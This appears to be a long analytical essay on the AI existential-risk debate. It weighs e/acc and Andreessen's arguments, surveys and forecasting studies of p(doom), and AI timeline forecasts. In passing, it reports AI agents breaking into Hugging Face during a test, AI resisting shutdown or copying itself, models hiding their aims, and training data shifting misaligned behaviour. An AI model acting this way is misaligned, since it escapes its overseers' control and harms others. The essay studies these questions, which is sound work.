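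He does offer a reason for valuing what nature favours. In his view, pleasure and pain are rough signals, shaped by evolution, of whether a creature is likely to survive and pass on its genes or ideas, so it would be better to aim at survival directly and measure progress by the energy a civilisation captures. He uses the Kardashev scale for this. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts scores

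*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which scores 0.7 on the Kardashev scale. The scale measures only energy use, so a civilisation that used the Sun's whole output would score about 2.1 even if it consisted entirely of paperclip factories.

Pain may well have evolved as a warning of danger, but a patient who is certain to survive an operation still wants an anaesthetic. Verdon compares critics who want a more human-centred measure to people who shouted at Galileo for saying that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. But Galileo had observations to support his claim, and no observation could show that energy use matters more than happiness.

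These values affect what a supporter would call doom. Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. Verdon expects some people to alter their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to develop separately from humans, and says he is at peace with all of it. He doesn't want machines to kill people, and hopes the two will live in symbiosis. He would also like to upload his own mind to a computer. On his view, a future in which conscious machines had gradually replaced humans could be a success, though many people who use the e/acc tag don't share his indifference to biology.

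Suppose a doomer and a supporter of this view agree that machines have a 40% chance of replacing humanity this century, and a 90% chance of being conscious if they do. Although their forecasts are identical, the doomer reports a p(doom) of 40% and the supporter reports 4%, because the supporter regards only replacement by unconscious machines as a catastrophe.

Jezos and Bayeslord are confident that the successors would be conscious. They write that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this, and some examples suggest otherwise. Presumably neither bacteria nor chess programs are conscious, yet bacteria have flourished for billions of years and chess programs beat the best human players. If Jezos and Bayeslord are wrong, rapid development could destroy consciousness, which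 is what they most want to spread.

### Andreessen's reasons for zero

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) uses some of the same language. He calls the market a form of intelligence and borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine". But he says this machine benefits people. He wants the human population to reach at least 50 billion, on Earth and eventually on other planets, and he calls humans the masters of technology.

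He argues that growth makes everything else possible and has only three sources. Populations are shrinking in much of the developed world and natural resources are limited, which leaves technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of what they invent, while the rest goes to everyone else. That finding describes who gained from past inventions, but it doesn't show that the next one will be safe.

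Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The harm from delay is real, and it can be compared with the benefit. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 30 million deaths. If the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.4 percentage points, it would save slightly more lives than that on average, about 33 million out of 8.2 billion. To favor the delay on these grounds, someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to believe that an extra year of safety work could remove a twenty-fifth of it. Andreessen's moral claim therefore depends on his estimate of the risk, since someone who puts it at zero has nothing to weigh against the 30 million deaths.

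In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that animals want to survive because they evolved over billions of years, whereas AI is code that people own and control. Fortune (2023) quoted his remark that AI is not going to come alive "any more than your toaster will".

But the coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, although it isn't alive. And OpenAI's agents were owned by people and still attacked Hugging Face.

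The e/acc founders are awkward allies for Andreessen, who thinks AI is safe because it takes no part in the struggle for survival. Verdon applies natural selection to all matter, including machines, and thinks everything that lasts does so by competing for energy. He told Manifold that current AI systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because people start them up for a task and then shut them down, but that this might change. If his theory is right, competition will favour systems that preserve themselves and gather resources, which doomers could use as an argument for alarm.

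Andreessen also calls the doomers' position unscientific and asks what observation would prove it wrong. This is a fair question, particularly for people who expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win. But being hard to test doesn't make a claim false, and Andreessen's own estimate of zero risk is no easier to test.

The rest of Andreessen's case is about the motives of people who warn about AI. He thinks some researchers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, some are paid to be alarmed, and others belong to what he calls an apocalypse cult. He also borrows an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of sincere belief and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He casts the heads of large companies as the bootleggers, who want AI regulation to keep out new competitors. The comparison may help predict who will benefit from a badly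 written law, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. Andreessen has interests of his own, since he invests in technology companies and, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, now sits on the US president's council of advisers on science and technology.

In critical notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen first promises AI tutors with infinite compassion and later dismisses the idea that AI could have motives at all. Like Andreessen, Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen has called people names instead of answering the question.

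The one danger Andreessen concedes is that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will use AI to do more harm. Many definitions of p(doom) would include a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic that killed most people. His p(doom) of zero is therefore consistent with his argument only if "doom" means an AI deciding for itself to kill everyone.

### Whether restrictions concentrate power

Verdon's practical case in the Manifold interview is mostly about power, and a person could accept it without accepting any of the physics. Hsu explained that a limit on AI works only if it covers every country, because a single holdout such as Singapore could pull ahead, so it needs something like a world government that controls all the computers that matter. In his outline of the argument, whoever runs that government can then control everyone else.

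Verdon adds that such power attracts people who want it for themselves, however decent the people who first held it were. He thinks Amodei is a good person who could lose his company to worse people. He most fears a future in which officials convince the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI, and keep a single powerful system that predicts people well enough to manufacture their consent to anything. He would rather spread AI widely, through open-source models and personal AIs that people own. He also wants legal protection for machine-generated speech and for owning AI hardware, modelled on the First and Second Amendments to the US constitution.

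Tyranny is a serious danger, and permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. But the argument works only against a complete and lasting worldwide ban. Requiring companies to let outsiders test their models doesn't take a world government. Countries have also used a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although those chemicals had affordable substitutes and a country gained little by cheating. Cheating on an AI treaty could be far more tempting.

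Verdon says the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest. An expensive licence that only the largest companies could afford would widen that gap, while a temporary limit on the most advanced models would let other developers catch up. Going faster could also widen it, if the leading company used its AI to build a better one before anyone else could.

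His own example fits this reading. He described a dispute that week between Anthropic and the US administration in which, he said, the company lost control over who could use its most powerful model. He said nobody would be discussing the dispute if OpenAI and xAI had models of the same class. If he is right, the trouble came from one company's lead, which it had gained without any pause or world government.

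Verdon's argument about enforcement is stronger. He says a ban would have to reach "every person in a basement" trying to build a computer. The most capable models now require huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Verdon's company, Extropic, is designing hardware that he hopes will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If it succeeds, inspectors would have to look for much smaller machines, and Verdon would have a large financial interest in unrestricted AI.

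He wants no regulation until people understand how the technology works. Amodei also thinks people don't understand it yet, but concludes that companies should slow down.

### Whether talk of doom brings it about

Verdon's other main claim is that doomers are helping to cause what they fear. He calls this "hyperstition", a term for a belief that makes itself come true. He argues that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, just as a car goes where the driver is looking.

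He proposes several mechanisms. Researchers who worry about viruses may create a dangerous one in a laboratory and let it escape. Similarly, he says, Anthropic trained a model for cybersecurity because it was preoccupied with bad outcomes, and the model was good at attacks. He also says doomers described superhuman AI so vividly that ambitious people decided to build it, and company leaders then used the idea to recruit talented staff. Finally, if AI systems come to value their own survival, people who talk about bombing data centres will have given them a reason to be hostile.

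The claim about recruitment has the most support. The interviewer mentioned that Sam Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit, and that people in Berkeley's AI safety circles regret having pushed the technology forward. The cybersecurity example is weaker, because any AI that is very good at writing and fixing programs will be good at finding their flaws, whatever its developers were worried about. Warnings can also prevent what they predict by giving people a reason to avoid it.

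Researchers have more directly tested another possible mechanism, in which a language model trained on many stories about treacherous AI learns to behave like the AI in those stories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

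*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports related experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training on stories about AIs behaving well improved the models' behaviour, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

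Verdon is right that descriptions of AI can influence how AI behaves, and that optimistic ones can help. But the experiments measure only how such texts affect a model, not how public warnings affect what people do, so they don't show that the warnings make a catastrophe more likely overall. The improvements at Anthropic came from researchers looking for misbehaviour and trying to prevent it, which is the kind of attention Verdon says is dangerous. Developers can also leave alarming texts out of the training data, or outweigh them with better ones, without asking anybody to stop writing them.

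## What surveys and forecasting studies found about the disagreement

The best-known estimates of the risk come from people who argue about it in public. Several groups have also collected estimates from researchers and forecasters, most of whom have not joined the public debate. A few of these groups have tried to find out why the estimates differ so much.

### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

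Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the group's October 2023 survey. The group emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each $50 to take part. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

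Each person got one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. Almost everyone also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Event | Answers | Mean | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
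|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 57%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16%. A median of 5% shows that at least half of the researchers said 5% or less. It would be the same if everyone who gave a higher figure had said 90%.

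Wording affected the answers too. People asked about the chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave higher figures than people asked about the chance of AI causing either outcome in any way. The first can't be more probable, because it is included in the second, and with groups this large the difference is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the event easier to imagine. Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

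The 15% response rate could also have biased the results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace argues that the result was not due to a surplus of respondents worried about extinction. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that people concerned about AI safety did not dominate the sample, although those who never replied may differ in ways nobody measured. Grace also concedes that she can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

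Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a slightly altered version of the general extinction question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. The new wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

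The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were not reliable forecasters even of their own field. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model solved one of these, Navier–Stokes, about three years later.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 answers for comparison in late 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares them with answers from 241 language models by 33 developers, whose median answer to the general extinction question was 10%. Language models learn from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers add little independent evidence.

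### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on existential risk in general or on particular threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

They mostly failed to do so on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI expert at 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general at 4.75%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues quote these figures in the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper and give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The experts' estimates were clearly higher than the superforecasters', but the sample was too small to show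 by how much.

A related study found an even stronger effect of wording than AI Impacts did. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when researchers gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers depend so heavily on wording, because somebody who meant one in a million would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. But the result is a reason to be wary of very low estimates as well as high ones, since nobody knows which form of the question gets people to report what they believe.

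The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four of the questions concerned three standard tests of language models and the date when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Across these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

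This is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better or that people should trust their higher estimates of the risk, because the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in two climate technologies, hydrogen made with renewable electricity and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and were further from the truth there. On short-range questions as a whole, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Participants with better records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Forecasting accuracy in this tournament was therefore no basis for choosing between the two groups' risk estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that skill at ordinary forecasting would carry over to AI catastrophe.

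The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI, 0.38%, was low partly because they thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. After the tournament they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Dividing 0.38% by 13% gives a risk of about 3% if AGI arrives, or slightly less, because the extinction estimate covers another thirty years. If they had become certain that AGI was coming and changed nothing else, their estimate would have risen about eightfold but remained far below any doomer's.

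Superforecasters have since become more impressed with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the source of the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

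Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of the economy or population. A takeover that left people alive in a growing economy run by AI would not count. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the gap was still large under a simpler definition.

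The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Even that question would probably close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

This is partly because a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% would still be at only about 1% after seeing evidence that made catastrophe ten times as likely. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong, other than a disaster that settled the question.

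The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether the harm could come this century and whether it would be final. Because the question changed both the period and the range of harms, the study can't show how much each mattered.

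The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is. Because the concerned participants were all experts and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, it is also hard to tell how much of the gap comes from differences in knowledge, forecasting habits or social circle.

### Experts in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel on AI. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes 339 experts, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

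Catastrophe here meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people, within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
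| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk for the century by five, which supports the view that some of the disagreement about doom comes from disagreement about timelines. But even when told to assume that AI overtakes people by 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 10%, which is closer to a centrist's estimate than to either extreme. The 10% includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a takeover without mass death, so it could be higher or lower than the same expert's p(doom).

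In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to protect people before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Most forecasters expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The public gave 35%.

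Readers cannot simply average the two scenarios to get an overall estimate, because the panel has not given the probability of each. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first described this as the probability of rapid progress, but the wording was changed after a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* objected. The two measures differ because a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

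Other recent estimates are higher because they cover disasters smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion, and the risks included unemployment and environmental damage. In March 2026, Metaculus users gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

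### Field's two clusters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9%, or at most ten people, worked on AI safety, and most of those had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

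The respondents rated nine statements, and Field found that certain answers tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off an AI that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an agent that might escape control expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner.

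Field calls these two distinct worldviews, but correlations alone don't show that people fall into two separate groups. The same answers would also correlate if opinion varied continuously from relaxed to worried. The totals also suggest considerable overlap. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they put the risk at 2% and often heard estimates of 50%.

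Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of the debate. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The alignment problem was more familiar, with 33% in the first group and 47% in the second. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

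Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. AI Impacts found a similar pattern, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

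In a small experiment, Field had respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. These included an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' views shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes people's views. However, the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration argued for two months and did not converge either, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

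### How common the positions are

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Field reports asking people whether they considered themselves doomers, centrists or accelerationists. Their surveys offer only rough proxies for these positions, and the proxies give different results.

Estimates of the risk suggest that doomers are a small minority of AI researchers. When AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, about one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more, so even fewer must have put it near 50%. About another 28% put it between 10% and 25%, a range typical of centrists. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

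Preferences about speed bear more directly on the dispute between accelerationists and their opponents. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. "Much faster" was chosen by 16% and "somewhat faster" by 23%, while 27% preferred the current speed, 30% "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower". Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower, and few wanted anything close to a halt. These answers date from 2023, before the incidents and the acceleration that changed Amodei's mind. The 16% who chose "much faster" may not hold broader accelerationist views, since someone might want faster AI only for its medical benefits.

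Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite two other surveys with different results. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A year later, 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% said they were pessimistic. The two results are compatible, because a person can be optimistic overall and still consider a catastrophe plausible.

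Supporters of e/acc are the hardest group to find in these studies. A survey of people who publish at academic conferences will miss most of the founders and investors drawn to the movement. Field's survey included industry professionals, but the 36% of them who preferred rapid development amount to only about half a dozen people. Sceptical forecasters are not good stand-ins for accelerationists either. Some members of the institute's panel gave low odds of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, and Verdon opposes such rules.

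## How fast each position expects AI to advance

The faster AI advances, the less time researchers have to work on safety before dangerous systems arrive, and the fewer warnings people get. Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. For example, a company might need three months to discover that one of its models is hiding its aims. If it builds a new generation every six months, it can fix the flaw before the next one, but if it builds one every month and each model helps train its successor, three more generations may have inherited the flaw by then.

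People who accept all this still disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*.

### Timeline and takeoff

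A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the speed of progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A person can expect a long wait followed by a fast takeoff. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that large language models will not become superintelligent, but that progress will be extremely fast once somebody finds the right method. If he is right, people will have years to prepare but almost no experience with the dangerous kind of system. Someone else might expect human-level AI next year and superintelligence twenty years later, which would leave two decades to study systems similar to the dangerous ones.

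A timeline also needs to specify which event it predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the dates when a capable system exists, when it changes the physical world, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. He also includes a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a difference. This point could pass well before anybody noticed.

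Takeoff depends mainly on whether each advance makes the next one come sooner. Take the progress that AI researchers used to make in a year as one step. If the next step takes a time *T*, and every later step takes *q* times as long as the one before, then *n* steps take

*T* × (1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose *T*, the time the first step takes, is one year, and each later step takes *q* times as long as the one before. If *q* is 0.5, ten steps take about two years. If *q* is 0.9, they take about six and a half years. *q* is above 1 if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and at 1.1 the ten steps take about 16 years. Two people who agree on how fast AI is advancing now can therefore expect very different takeoffs if they disagree about *q*.

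### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The group has since moved its dates later, and then earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
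|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the likeliest year; medians later |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | Probably 2027, unless developers slow down |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so capable that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write software. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. Wennerberg describes this later milestone as matching an employee of an AI laboratory, which makes the forecast sound much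 more modest than it is.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, which would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

Then in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

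They then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. They also ran their older, more detailed model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those futures reached the milestone by February 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do virtually all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so they expect a short takeoff as well as a short timeline.

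The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several use the same estimates from Anthropic. In the older model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of its most bullish forecaster. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high, and keeping only the futures that match the figure assumes that the model was wrong.

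Forecasts of this kind can also depend heavily on one uncertain input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The paper notes that changing one of those 33 could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do gets easier than the last. By August, the AI Futures Project shared some of this concern, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods that relied less on task length in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

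Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He also reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Amodei expects AI to advance nearly as fast as the doomers expect. In late November he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement but "may be capable of it in the near future", and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so. In September he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He differs from Kokotajlo mostly over how well developers could manage such rapid progress.

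### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by businesses and governments. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Hospitals, banks and courts will similarly need time to change their procedures and confirm that AI systems are reliable.

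On this view, slow adoption keeps the risk low because people can find faults while AI still has limited responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater ability automatically brings greater power. An organisation decides what a system may do and can restrict the system's access, monitor it and audit its work.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters on where they agreed. They wrote that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, but that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future. That narrows the dispute to whether such AI is coming soon. Kapoor still had doubts in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), he was not surprised that AI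 models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The argument from slow adoption works well for hospitals and factories but less well for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research long before they sell it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so customers' caution could not have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI can tighten its controls. That reply holds only if companies learn from incidents faster than their models improve.

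### Fast progress and high risk are separate beliefs

The e/acc founders expect changes as large as any that doomers describe, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether people should welcome that future. Jensen Huang, an accelerationist only in the broader sense, said in 2024 that within five years AI would do well on every test people could think of, yet he calls talk of AI wiping out humanity nonsense.

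LeCun thinks the risk is small and also doubts present methods. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn how the physical world works, and that human-level AI will need a different design. He also used to argue that errors would accumulate. If a language model has a probability *e* of making a mistake at each word, the chance of it writing *n* words without one is

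(1 − *e*)*ⁿ*.

By LeCun's formula, a model with a 1% chance of error on each word would write 1,000 words without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that models never correct a mistake, and they now check their work, run their own code and fix what fails. They often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day, which the formula implied they could not do. LeCun's doubts about whether these models can understand the physical world do not depend on the formula.

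The table sorts some of these people by what they expect and how worried they are.

| | Catastrophe at least 10% likely | Catastrophe very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people soon | Kokotajlo, Irving, Amodei | Huang |
| Later, or not by present methods | Byrnes; Carlsmith in 2022 | LeCun; Narayanan and Kapoor, who decline to give a number |

Carlsmith belongs in the lower row because his report gave AI only a 65% chance of becoming capable enough by 2070. Greenblatt is also worried about AI risk but did not expect this year's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

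METR also separates the two questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Measurements of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining training records, test scores for unreleased models, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the doubled pace.

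The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

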